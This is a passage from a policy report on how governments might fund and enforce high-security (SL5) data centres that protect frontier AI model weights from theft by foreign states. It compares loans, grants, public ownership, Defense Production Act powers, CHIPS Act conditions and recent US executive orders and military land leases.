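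Anthropic has since provided a real case. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage in which he gives two main reasons. These are better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

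Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, away from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

This seems to be evidence against the premise. A leading company gave up time partly for security without waiting for its rivals, a law or a grant, and its shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. The share price is weak evidence because Anthropic had been on the stock market for only 11 days. Investors may also have been reacting to unconfirmed rumours that weekend, which Nolan mentions, of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

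The delay may also have set Anthropic back only a little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic stopped one pretraining run but continued its other research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for the next stage of training anyway.

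SL5 would be a much bigger sacrifice. A 10 per cent slowdown of all research would set a company back more than five weeks every year, and it could not avoid the delay by moving staff to other projects. Anthropic's decision shows that a leading developer will take a modest step alone, but it is little evidence of whether any developer would accept a lasting disadvantage, or whether one in third place would do as much as Anthropic did.

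In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", but says that good practices attract recruits and that other companies then copy them. He has an obvious interest in this view, since it supports his company's strategy. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

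A binding rule of that kind would also weaken the case for subsidies. If every American developer had to meet the same security standard, none would fall behind another by doing so, and the state would not need to pay them. This is a good reply to the second premise, but the rule would not bind Chinese developers, and American developers would still have to wait for somebody to design a suitable accelerator. The rule would also be harder on small developers, because some costs, such as guards and secure software tools, do not fall in proportion to the size of the site. The race between American companies is therefore a strong argument for a common rule but a rather weak one for subsidising them all.

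### What only the state can supply

However much it spends, a developer cannot get some of what it needs without the government's agreement. In Nevo's plan, intelligence agencies would warn companies about attempts to steal or sabotage their models, and officials would speed up security clearances for key staff. The government would also license or release protections against hardware tampering, some of which it has previously kept to itself, and the Defense Department would help with physical security.

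IAPS notes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, so a government-run site would not necessarily be safer. This does not weaken the case for sharing what the agencies know.

The third premise is the strongest, but it justifies fairly little public spending. If the agencies assigned 200 specialists to AI developers at a cost of $400,000 each per year, the total would be $80 million, less than 1 per cent of the yearly cost of one gigawatt site. Finding the specialists may be harder than paying them, because they would have to leave other important work. The government could also charge the companies for the specialists' time, so a need for government help does not by itself mean that taxpayers should pay.

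### Whether aid would replace private money

The largest companies could clearly afford the extra security. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investment in 2025, 84 per cent more than the year before. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the biggest American technology companies' spending on AI computing at about $670 billion for 2026, or about 2 per cent of US GDP. An extra $13 billion over four years for one gigawatt site averages $3.25 billion a year, about half of one per cent of that spending. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public money on such a lucrative industry.

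A developer that rents its data centres from these companies may also have access to a lot of money. According to Ortutay, Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. The illustrative extra cost of a gigawatt SL5 site is about 14 to 16 per cent of that sum. Share proceeds are not profits, and Anthropic also has to pay for computing and staff. But the offering shows that investors will finance a frontier developer on a scale that makes SL5 affordable, at least for the leaders. Smaller developers may find it much harder to raise the money.

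Aid to companies this rich may replace money they would have spent anyway. If a government gives a developer $6 billion for security measures on which the developer would otherwise have spent $5 billion of its own, the public pays $6 billion for $1 billion of additional security. The government cannot easily detect this, because only the developer knows what it would have spent without the grant, and it has an incentive to understate that amount.

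Supporters of public funding can answer this by being selective about what the government funds. Public money is much less likely to replace private money if it pays for things that no single company has a good reason to buy, such as a pilot whose results everyone can use or the first design of a secure accelerator. It is very likely to replace private money if it pays for ordinary accelerators, which developers already buy in huge numbers and which make up most of the cost of a site.

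The objection that a company would have built the site anyway is also weaker if the government needs the site for its own work. Nevo wants the pilots to host sensitive government work, so part of the money would be an ordinary purchase. The government would then have to compare the price with that of other ways of doing the same work.

Governments could replace some of the cash with help to open sites sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a gigawatt site three months earlier would be worth about $1.8 billion, close to the low estimate of the extra construction cost. Faster permits would cost taxpayers little, as long as officials still carried out the checks that make the site secure.

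### What a lead of a few months is worth

Another objection is that even perfect protection would not keep a capability out of rivals' hands for long. In the announcement that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a Chinese company can build an equally good model nine months later, keeping the weights safe delays its access to that capability by nine months at most.

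*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, makes a similar point with an economic model. Once somebody has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Export controls and similar measures can raise the cost for a while but may not contain the capability permanently. Sytsma recommends using this delay to develop safeguards and defences, especially controls on the other things needed to cause harm with the capability.

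The objection is right about any single model, but a building lasts much longer than a model. By the time rivals match the first model trained at the site, the developer will probably have a better one there, which it will most need to protect. The site could therefore protect a series of short leads. It would do so less well if the developer's training methods leaked, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn could also erode a technological lead.

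Security also slows the developer down, so its benefits have to outweigh the delay. Suppose the developer is nine months ahead of its foreign rivals and a theft would wipe out the lead. SL5 reduces the chance of a theft over the next year to 5 per cent but slows research by 10 per cent, which shortens the lead by 1.2 months. The expected lead with SL5 is 0.95 × 7.8, or 7.4 months. Without it, the expected lead is nine months multiplied by the chance that nobody steals the model. SL5 therefore gives a longer expected lead if the chance of a theft without it is more than about 18 per cent. If the developer is six months ahead, the threshold rises to 24 per cent.

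These thresholds are low enough to make the investment reasonable for anyone who thinks a leading state is seriously trying to steal the weights. The same calculation weakens the objection that a binding rule would simply help China, because the restrictions could preserve more of the American lead by stopping thefts than they would lose by slowing research. Someone who thinks a theft is unlikely, or that the restrictions would slow research by 30 per cent, should reach the opposite conclusion.

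Protection against tampering keeps its value when rivals catch up. A backdoor in a model that the armed forces or a power grid depends on is just as dangerous if China has an equally good model. The value of protection against secret theft depends much more on what people do with the months they gain. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, for example, nine months may be enough to repair the most important systems before a hostile state has a similar tool. If nobody starts the repairs, the public will have paid for a delay that brought little benefit.

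## Forms of public funding and the conditions attached

A government that wants to share the cost of SL5 can build the site itself, lend money, buy computing, fund research, or offer land and electricity. Each choice covers a different part of the cost and gives the state different powers over the developer. The table applies all five to the one-gigawatt site priced earlier. An ordinary version costs $44 billion. SL5 adds roughly $5 billion for special construction and hardware, $3.4 billion from slower research over four years, and $3.75 billion if the site opens six months late.

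| Instrument | Who pays | Who owns the site | Who bears a delay | What the state can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public construction, private operator | The state, about $49 billion | The state | The state | Any design or access rule, and a new operator if the old one fails |
| Loan or guarantee | The developer, with cheaper credit | The developer | The developer, or the state if the developer goes bankrupt | Security terms until the developer repays |
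| Advance purchase of computing | The developer at first, then the state as it uses the computing | The developer | The developer | Accreditation before the first payment |
| Research grant | The state, for missing technology only | The developer | The developer | Published results, equal access for all buyers |
| Land, power and permits | The developer, with some public lending for power plants | The developer, perhaps on leased federal land | The developer | Security commitments in the lease or permit |

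### A public site with a private operator

Nevo proposes public ownership for full-scale sites. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead construction, and public-private partnerships would run the finished sites, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. At most of those laboratories, the department owns the land and buildings, covers the contractor's costs and pays it a fee. This arrangement gives the state more control than any other, because the state can require SL5 in the design and replace an operator that fails an inspection without buying the building.

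The state also takes nearly all the financial risk. It pays about $49 billion at the start and some $30 billion for new accelerators every four years. It could recover most of this by renting computing capacity to developers at the ordinary price. But if developers stay away, the state is left with chips that lose $625 million in value each month. Some developers probably would stay away, because work at the site would be slower and the state would own the machines that held their model weights. A small pilot costing less than $1 billion would test demand.

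Annual budgets can also cause delays. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* describes the stopgap law that funds US agencies until 11 December 2026. The law holds most programmes at the previous year's funding level and bars the use of defence funds to start new production. A similar restriction could delay a new data centre programme's first orders.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* suggests using national emergency powers to speed up construction of secure data centres for the Defense Department. One of the laws it cites lets the department use unspent construction money for military projects that Congress has not authorised. The first Trump administration used that law to divert $3.6 billion to the border wall. A similar sum would pay for several pilots but would cover less than a tenth of the cost of a one-gigawatt site.

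### Loans and advance purchases

A below-market loan saves the developer much less than the amount lent. If the state lent $5 billion for the special construction and hardware at 2.5 percentage points below the market rate, and the developer repaid a tenth each year, it would save about $690 million in interest over ten years. That is 6 per cent of the full $12 billion cost of SL5. Lending the whole $49 billion on the same terms would save the developer $6.7 billion, but most of the loan would go on accelerators. IFP puts their useful life at around four years, so the developer would still owe money for chips it had already scrapped.

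With a guarantee, the state promises to repay a private lender if the developer cannot, so the public pays only if that happens. Both loans and guarantees can include security terms, but a rich developer can escape them by repaying early with money from elsewhere.

Public lending suits power plants better than accelerators. IFP says a gas turbine takes about 20 years to pay for itself. It wants public lending for small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants, which private lenders consider too uncertain.

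In an advance purchase, the state promises to buy computing from the site once it meets the standard. A fifth of the capacity for four years would ordinarily cost about $1.7 billion a year. If the state also paid a fifth of the SL5 costs, its annual bill would rise to $2.3 billion, and the developer would still have to cover the other four fifths of those costs. If the state paid all the SL5 costs, its annual bill would be $4.7 billion, nearly three times the ordinary price.

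An advance purchase protects taxpayers, since they pay nothing until the site opens, but it may not persuade a developer to build something unproven. IFP gives the example of NuScale, an American reactor company. A group of Utah utilities had signed up for 26 per cent of a planned NuScale plant's output. When costs rose, the company asked them to take 80 per cent at about one and a half times the price. They declined, and the deal fell through. A training site that depends on accelerators nobody has designed yet would carry a similar risk. An inference site built mostly from existing parts is a better candidate for an advance purchase.

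### Grants for missing technology

IAPS recommends public money for defences that the market has neglected, such as hardening AI chips against side-channel attacks and preventing the removal of model weights. It proposes that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, create two programme manager posts, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. It also suggests grants for small companies, contracts outside the usual procurement rules, and prizes.

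A prize costs the public nothing if nobody wins, but contestants want a larger prize to compensate for the risk of losing. If a secure accelerator costs $500 million to develop, a chipmaker with an even chance of winning would want a prize of at least $1 billion, less whatever it expected to earn from selling the chip. An ordinary grant costs less than a prize if the team succeeds, but the money is wasted if the team fails.

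Nevo wants publicly funded hardware to reach at least level 5 on the government's nine-level technology readiness scale, which roughly means it works in a realistic test. A chipmaker would still have to turn it into a product. If a two-year programme began in January 2027 and the chips then took the three and a half years assumed earlier, they would arrive in mid-2032. Research grants are therefore the most urgent of the five instruments, though they cost the least. Nevo also proposes public testbeds where specialists would attack AI hardware, which could help chipmakers find flaws before they send a design to the factory.

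The state can require a chipmaker that accepts a grant to offer the protected chip to every American developer on equal terms. It would be much harder to ask this of a company that had paid for the design with its own money.

### Special Compute Zones

IFP's early 2025 proposal for Special Compute Zones relies less on cash. In these zones, the federal government would make it easy to build training clusters of at least five gigawatts, five times the size of the imagined site. Possible locations include federal land, areas with nuclear plants and the sites of coal plants that are about to close. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, companies would commit to defending their sites against the most sophisticated attackers.

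This offer is attractive because electricity is slow to get. IFP estimates that electricity costs only about 5 per cent as much per year as the hardware, but a new transmission line takes ten years on average. By the Carnegie estimate, opening a gigawatt site three months sooner is worth $1.8 billion, which works out to $600 million a month. At that rate, the developer would need to open about eight months sooner to recover the $5 billion of special construction and hardware, and 20 months sooner to recover the full $12 billion.

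The state has the most influence over a developer before it grants what the developer wants. Officials can inspect the walls and shielding before they allow the power connection. They have less influence over later conduct, such as staff vetting and network isolation, because they cannot take back the months the developer has gained and would hesitate to cut power to a running site.

The security requirements in the proposal also need updating. IFP lists existing American schemes, including the Defense Department's certification for contractors and the strictest federal baseline for cloud services. It admits that these are not a complete set of defences against the most sophisticated attackers, and the proposal predates the draft SL5 standard by more than a year. A new agreement could refer to the draft, but it would have to name the version, since few companies would agree to building rules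 that might change during construction.

### Whether the Defense Production Act is in force

IFP's plan depends heavily on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence. Title I lets the president require suppliers to fill certain orders before all others. IFP would use it for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear, and for components such as the steel in transformer cores. Prioritising orders does not add any turbines. In early 2025 the largest manufacturer had reportedly sold out beyond 2030, so supplying the AI site would make another customer wait longer.

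Title III allows loans, purchase commitments and other support for expanding production. The Act's definition of national defence includes energy production and construction, so IFP thinks Title III could finance power plants for AI sites, with security conditions attached. Nobody had used Title III for AI data centres when IFP wrote. IFP also suggests that a clause allowing Title III loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law" might let agencies shorten or waive environmental reviews. It concedes that waiving them would break with current practice, so opponents would probably sue.

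These powers expire unless Congress renews them. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts reports that most of the Act, including the priority and financing powers, expired on 30 September 2025. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says the lapse lasted from October to November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the annual defence law of December 2025 then moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026.

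The stopgap budget law of September 2026 appears to have renewed the Act's powers again. The text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes a section extending the Act, and the sections just before it run to 11 December 2026. The powers are therefore very probably in force in early December, but may expire within days unless Congress acts. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend them by five years. Without a multi-year extension, a developer planning a three-year project could not count on new loans or priority orders during construction.

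Four provisions of the Act never expire. One of them lets competing companies make joint agreements for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. Developers could use it to jointly order the same security features from a chipmaker.

A September 2026 executive order made the Defense Production Act's energy powers easier to use. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that the two departments can now each use some of these powers independently. The Interior Department manages much of the federal land where a zone might be built, and the Energy Department has experience lending to power projects.

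Powers this broad also make favouritism easier. Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that administrations of both parties have used the law to subsidise favoured industries. Schadlow warns in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that, without a clear plan, the law could benefit particular companies without strengthening the defence industry. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes recent payments, including one for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. A developer with political connections might likewise get land and turbines ahead of a rival with a better security plan. Publishing the selection criteria before companies apply would make this harder.

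### What happened to the CHIPS Act conditions

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, is the most recent precedent IFP cites for attaching security conditions to public money. Applicants had to certify that they would not expand certain advanced manufacturing or research in countries such as China and Russia, and to show how they would protect their manufacturing processes and research data. The Commerce Department could require regular security reports and reclaim money from companies that broke the conditions. A 2009 programme for electricity grids had already required every recipient to have a cybersecurity plan.

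The government gave up some of these powers over Intel, which had won the largest award. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the company in exchange for $8.9 billion awarded but not yet paid. Intel announced that the repayment and profit-sharing terms on an earlier $2.2 billion would end. An amended agreement then removed project milestones and brought forward the payment of $5.7 billion, but kept limits on expansion in certain countries.

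This is mixed evidence on whether conditions can be relied on. The limit most closely connected with national security survived, but Intel no longer had to show progress before receiving the money. Most conditions for an SL5 site, such as finishing the shielding or passing an attack test, resemble the milestones the government dropped. Public shareholding creates another difficulty, because a government that fines a company it partly owns reduces the value of its own shares.

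### Funding compared with rules

A developer can avoid the conditions by turning down all five forms of support, but it could not turn down a legal requirement. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes four approaches that range from binding law to self-regulation. It draws on interviews and on seven American compliance schemes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The security ratings in the table come from the study, while the last column is this report's judgement about how public money could fit.

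| Approach | Developers covered | Security achieved | Possible use of public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | Helping smaller developers comply |
| Authorisation for federal use | Those that want to sell to the government | Medium | Advance purchases from authorised sites |
| Certification run by the industry | Volunteers | Medium to low | Sharing the cost of audits |
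| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers, unevenly | Low | Research grants, attack tests |

Only the enforced standards would explicitly aim to protect against state attackers. They would require an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department, and Mitch and colleagues expect them to burden the industry most. The ratings are informed judgements based on other industries, where few companies face a billion-dollar intelligence operation.

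The number of developers covered matters because a thief may need only one good model. Suppose five developers have comparable models, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 67 per cent. If three developers accept public money and each reduces its risk to 5 per cent, the chance falls to 45 per cent. If a rule makes all five reduce their risk to 5 per cent, it falls to 23 per cent. Voluntary funding would reduce the chance by less if the thief concentrated on the two companies that had not taken the money.

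However, a rule cannot produce missing technology. If Congress forbade developers to train the most dangerous models outside an SL5 site before a suitable accelerator existed, the law would amount to a ban on training them. It would make sense to fund the research and a pilot now, and to impose the requirement once somebody has shown that a company can meet it.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (30 November 2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and "not a private business decision". This is a reason not to rely only on support that a company can decline. They address their proposals to the president, who can direct agencies, set terms for federal purchases and use the Defense Production Act while it is in force. But only Congress can provide tens of billions of dollars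 or create the regulator that Mitch and colleagues describe.

### Checking that the developer delivers

The draft SL5 standard lets a company certify its own site. This is hard to defend when public funding depends on the certificate, because the people who sign it work for the company that receives the money. A government department that has paid for a site also wants it to open, so the agency that accredits the site should be separate from the one that funds it.

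Full government accreditation may be too slow for a developer that has to switch to SL5 within six months. As a compromise, officials could accredit the empty building. The company would then certify the last steps of the switch, such as cutting outside connections, and a government team would test them within a few weeks.

The agreement must also specify how inspectors will look for problems. In the two voluntary certification schemes that Mitch and colleagues outline, the main checks are incident reports, regular vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside assessors. Vulnerability scans mostly find known flaws, so they provide little evidence of whether a site could resist an intelligence service that uses unknown ones. The government-enforced version adds in-person inspections, penetration tests by an independent government team, and protection for whistleblowers. Public funding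 for SL5 should require these stronger checks, even if the developer joins voluntarily.

The quarterly attacks by intelligence agencies that Nevo proposes would be the most demanding check. If each attack had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding a given serious weakness, a year's four attacks would all miss it about 6 per cent of the time. But a team that misses a weakness once may well miss it again for the same reason, so the agencies should change the team and method each time.

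Repayment clauses deter breaches only if the state is likely to discover them. Suppose a state gives a developer $5 billion, and the developer could save $3.4 billion by secretly ignoring the restrictions that slow its research. If the only penalty is returning the grant, a developer that cares only about money will cheat unless the chance of discovery is above 68 per cent. If the developer has to repay double, the threshold falls to 34 per cent.

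It is easier to withhold money than to get it back. IFP suggests paying out loans for power projects as each project reaches its milestones. A grant for an SL5 site could work the same way, with a third paid when the enclosure passes inspection, a third at accreditation, and the rest over four years as the site passes attack tests. The developer would have to borrow in the meantime, but a company able to raise tens of billions of dollars could manage this.

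### Objections to the state's role

The most obvious objection is that spies and insiders defeat government security too. In 2016 a CIA employee copied many of the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network. An internal task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure equals 17 copies of a two-terabyte model. The CIA did not notice until WikiLeaks published some of the material a year later. The task force blamed poor monitoring, shared administrator passwords and weak control of removable drives.

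The case is a good reason not to trust a site merely because the government runs it. But the SL5 design addresses each of those failures by limiting outgoing data, strictly controlling drives and requiring a second person to be present for sensitive work. A public site should therefore have to pass the same accreditation and attack tests as a private one, with testers from outside the department that owns it.

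AI sites could also increase the exposure of the national laboratories, some of which work on nuclear weapons. Putting a frontier AI site beside one of these would give a foreign intelligence service two targets in one place. It would also bring in thousands of construction workers, followed by researchers from private companies. This is a strong argument against sharing a campus with a weapons laboratory, but a much weaker one against Nevo's proposal, which copies how the laboratories divide ownership and operation without requiring their land. A separate site with its own guards, network and staff would avoid most of the problem.

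Public ownership could also concentrate power. A government that controls the building may be able to decide who uses the models inside, or demand the weights for itself. The Institute for Law & AI concluded from press reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. A developer whose only copy of its weights was in a state-owned building would find it harder to resist such a threat.

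The public might not learn how the government used this control. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, which left outsiders unsure which models it covered. IFP's plan would add to the secrecy. IFP suggests using classification rules to withhold environmental reviews from the public, and notes that this would make projects harder for opponents to challenge in court.

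Some secrecy is necessary because a published floor plan would help an attacker, but the government can disclose a site's cost, operator, security standard and access rules without revealing where the weights are. The contract could also let the developer keep ownership of its weights and split the decryption key between the developer and the government, so that neither could run a model alone. These safeguards would make a quiet takeover difficult. They would offer less protection against a president willing to use compulsory powers, which also apply to privately owned sites. The objection therefore applies most to public ownership of the largest training sites and least to research grants, which give the state no control over a model.

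Finally, officials may waive the conditions when they are in a hurry to build. Suppose a finished site fails accreditation and needs six more months of work. The delay would cost the owner about $3.75 billion in idle chips, and the politicians who promised the site would also want it open. A temporary waiver would satisfy both, but it would help attackers by letting the site operate before the work was done.

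Congress could make such waivers harder to grant by specifying which conditions nobody may waive and requiring officials to report any other waiver. Making enforcement less expensive would also help. If the site can do ordinary work while it waits for accreditation, with guards and delivery checks already at full strength, its accelerators do not stand idle. Officials would then only have to keep the most sensitive models out until the site passes, which is a much easier decision than closing it.

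## What governments have funded and required so far

Governments have mostly offered AI data centres land, faster permits and computing grants, and have seldom asked them to defend against foreign states in return. The clearest exception is a US executive order from January 2025, which was in force for just over six months.

### Biden's order on federal land

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on their own land where a company could build and run a frontier AI data centre by the end of 2027. Companies would be able to lease the land and get help obtaining permits, but would receive no cash. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), required leaseholders to pay market rent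 and the costs of environmental reviews, new power lines and eventual demolition.

The order addressed security before any buildings were designed. Applicants would normally submit a security plan covering who and what could enter the site, and the departments would consider it when choosing winners. Each lease would then require the company to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, with model weights listed among the things to protect. Companies also had to report their investors, and the departments could limit the role of any investor they considered a risk.

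These terms would have bound a company only through its lease, and the departments could omit any term they judged to be against the public interest. The order also set no level of protection. It told NIST to identify "available standards and guidelines", but FAI later found that the standards in common use do not define model weights as critical data. A leaseholder might have met all of those standards without shielding any walls. NIST's AI Safety Institute was also to write guidelines for frontier training, which could have covered some of what those standards left out.

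One of the other terms required leaseholders to plan to offer start-ups and small firms computing capacity they did not need for frontier training. This is a reasonable return for public land, but it would have made a site harder to defend. At SL5, those customers would need a separate building with no connection to the weights.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, through section 4 of Executive Order 14318, according to the legal database Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revocation ended the order's security terms more than five months before the target date for starting construction. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticises the old order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements".

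The new order offers developers more support. It speeds up environmental reviews, opens federal land and polluted industrial sites to data centres, and requires the Commerce Department to set up financial support, possibly including loans, grants and purchase agreements. It has no equivalent of the earlier clause on model weights. The administration could have dropped the climate terms and kept that clause, so the change probably reflects a preference for speed more than a considered judgement about security.

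The episode also shows why the choice of legal instrument matters. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order by issuing a new one, but a signed lease is a contract that the government would have had to renegotiate, as it did with Intel's CHIPS Act award.

### A plan, a draft standard and a memorandum

On the day of the revocation, the administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan says that data centres where the government uses AI on its most sensitive data must resist the most determined and capable state attackers, a requirement close to RAND's definition of SL5. It also recommends new technical standards for high-security AI data centres and wider use of classified computing by government agencies.

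The passage covers military and intelligence use but not companies' own training clusters. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model from its developer before the model reached a protected government site. The plan only makes recommendations, so it does not bind companies or provide money.

NIST's draft of July 2026 is the main public result so far. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out the plan's call for standards. It is voluntary, but NIST's publications often become compulsory for anyone who sells to the government. Federal procurement rules already require contractors to apply NIST's general catalogue of controls and, for specific purchases, its guide to supply-chain risk. Wiley expects similar requirements to follow from this draft. It also notes that the draft divides responsibility among the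 operator, the tenants and the owner of the model, but focuses mostly on the operator's duties. At a public site with a private operator, this could leave it unclear who is responsible if a developer handles its own weights carelessly.

NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026. Its separate project on buildings and staff covers the parts that are slowest to change. A developer that needs a site in 2029 and expects construction to take three years can't wait for that project.

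In June 2026 Trump sent the national security agencies a memorandum that directs them to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries, and calls for closer partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). This goes further than the Action Plan because it covers the models themselves as well as the government's use of them. Such a memorandum binds agencies, but applies to companies only if they sign contracts or agree to cooperate. It could still provide what only the state can supply, such as warnings from intelligence agencies.

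A separate executive order from the same month as the memorandum gives priority to the cyber defence of military and civilian government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Protecting those systems does little for weights stored in a private data centre. At the end of November, Feldman and colleagues were still urging the president to treat developers' security as a national responsibility, so they evidently did not think the June measures were enough.

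### Nuclear sites and military bases

In July 2025, the US Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. All four have a history of nuclear work, a lot of land and room for new power plants. Private companies would fund and run the data centres. The armed forces have made similar offers.

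| Location | Land on offer | Developer | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Energy Department sites | Parts of existing nuclear sites | Private companies, by competition | Original target: end of 2027 |
| Five Air Force bases | 3,101 acres in total | Private companies, by competition | Depends on the leases |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | About 1,384 acres | Carlyle, conditionally selected | Expected by fiscal 2027 |
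| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (Army) | About 1,201 acres | CyrusOne, conditionally selected | Expected by 2029 |

In October 2025 the Air Force asked for proposals to lease land at its bases for data centres. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, two thirds of the land is at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and bidders had to offer at least market value plus about $250,000 for administrative costs. They also had to show financial backing and experience of building data centres. Each project had to cost at least $500 million and add at least 100 megawatts of demand, according to Inside Defense's *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*. These conditions test a company's ability to finish a large project, but not its ability to keep out an intelligence service.

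The Army picked its two developers in March 2026. The property news service CoStar says military bases offer plentiful land, established security perimeters and, often, distance from housing. The land and perimeters matter a lot for SL5 because a retrofit can't supply either.

If the 1,384-acre Fort Bliss site were square, each side would be about 2.4 kilometres long, and a hall in the middle would be about 1.2 kilometres from the nearest edge. That distance would keep casual eavesdroppers and neighbouring tenants well away, but the racks would still need shielding.

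The perimeter's value depends on where it runs. If the data centre is inside the guarded part of a base, the developer gets a fence, gates and armed guards, but thousands of construction workers and then a stream of technicians have to come through those gates. If the base moves its fence to keep them out, the data centre is still on military land but loses that protection. The same choice arises at Oak Ridge and Savannah River, where nuclear weapons work takes place elsewhere on the site. Putting the data centre outside the old fence with its own guards is probably better at all of these sites, though it gives up part of what made the land attractive.

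The planned use is a bigger obstacle. The Air Force may buy services from its tenants, but Inside Defense reports that the leases are aimed at commercial developments. A commercial inference site needs connections to its customers, which an isolated network cannot have. The developers could still build one isolated hall beside the ordinary ones, and the military services could cheaply require a strong floor, high ceilings and empty land around one building while they negotiate the leases.

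Some members of Congress have tried to add security conditions. An amendment submitted to the House Armed Services Committee would require an assessment of the supply chain for a data centre on a military base, including parts from hostile countries, and security requirements for the staff who build and run it. The Defense Department would also report every year on the military uses of the site's computing. The amendment covers the right subjects, but a site could be assessed and still be weak. *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* (Picon and Davidson, 2026) reports that the committee rejected data-centre amendments in June but accepted one on foreign components.

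### The dispute over foreign components

The committee accepted an amendment by Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican. It would bar companies that lease Defense Department land from installing or operating data centre equipment with certain circuit boards, advanced chips and other components. The department would decide which components are a security risk because of their origin, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026).

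Mills said the amendment would keep Chinese components out of data centres on military installations and promote American business. Quesada (2026) reports in *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components* that the Printed Circuit Board Association of America praised him for it. The association's members would gain from the ban, which is a reason to give its support less weight but doesn't weaken the security argument.

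The Army objected at once. In June a senior official told reporters that American industry does not yet make some of the necessary parts, so the rule would discourage companies from investing, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026). In July the Army warned that the provision could jeopardise more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment. Federal News Network's *AI data centers* quotes an Army official who wanted Congress to reward firms for choosing secure federal sites rather than obstruct them.

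At Epoch AI's typical price, $1.3 billion buys about 30 megawatts of complete data centre, or the land, buildings and utilities for about 93 megawatts without any IT hardware, so it may cover only the first phase of the projects. The Army's estimate of the damage may also be biased, because the Army wants the projects to go ahead. The practical objection still holds, because a company cannot install a part that no permitted supplier makes.

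The Army also correctly notes that the ban would apply only on military land, so a developer could avoid it by building the same hall with the same parts on private land a few miles away. That would leave the model weights no safer, although it would stop anyone using a transmitter hidden in a server to listen to activities on the base. The provision makes sense as protection for military bases, but a rule meant to protect frontier models would have to cover them wherever they are.

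The provision is also an imprecise supply-chain security measure, because some untrusted parts are more dangerous than others. The department would choose which parts to ban, so it could start with controllers and firmware and leave simpler components until other suppliers exist. That would address much of the Army's objection. The ban would still miss parts altered in a trusted country or on the way to the site.

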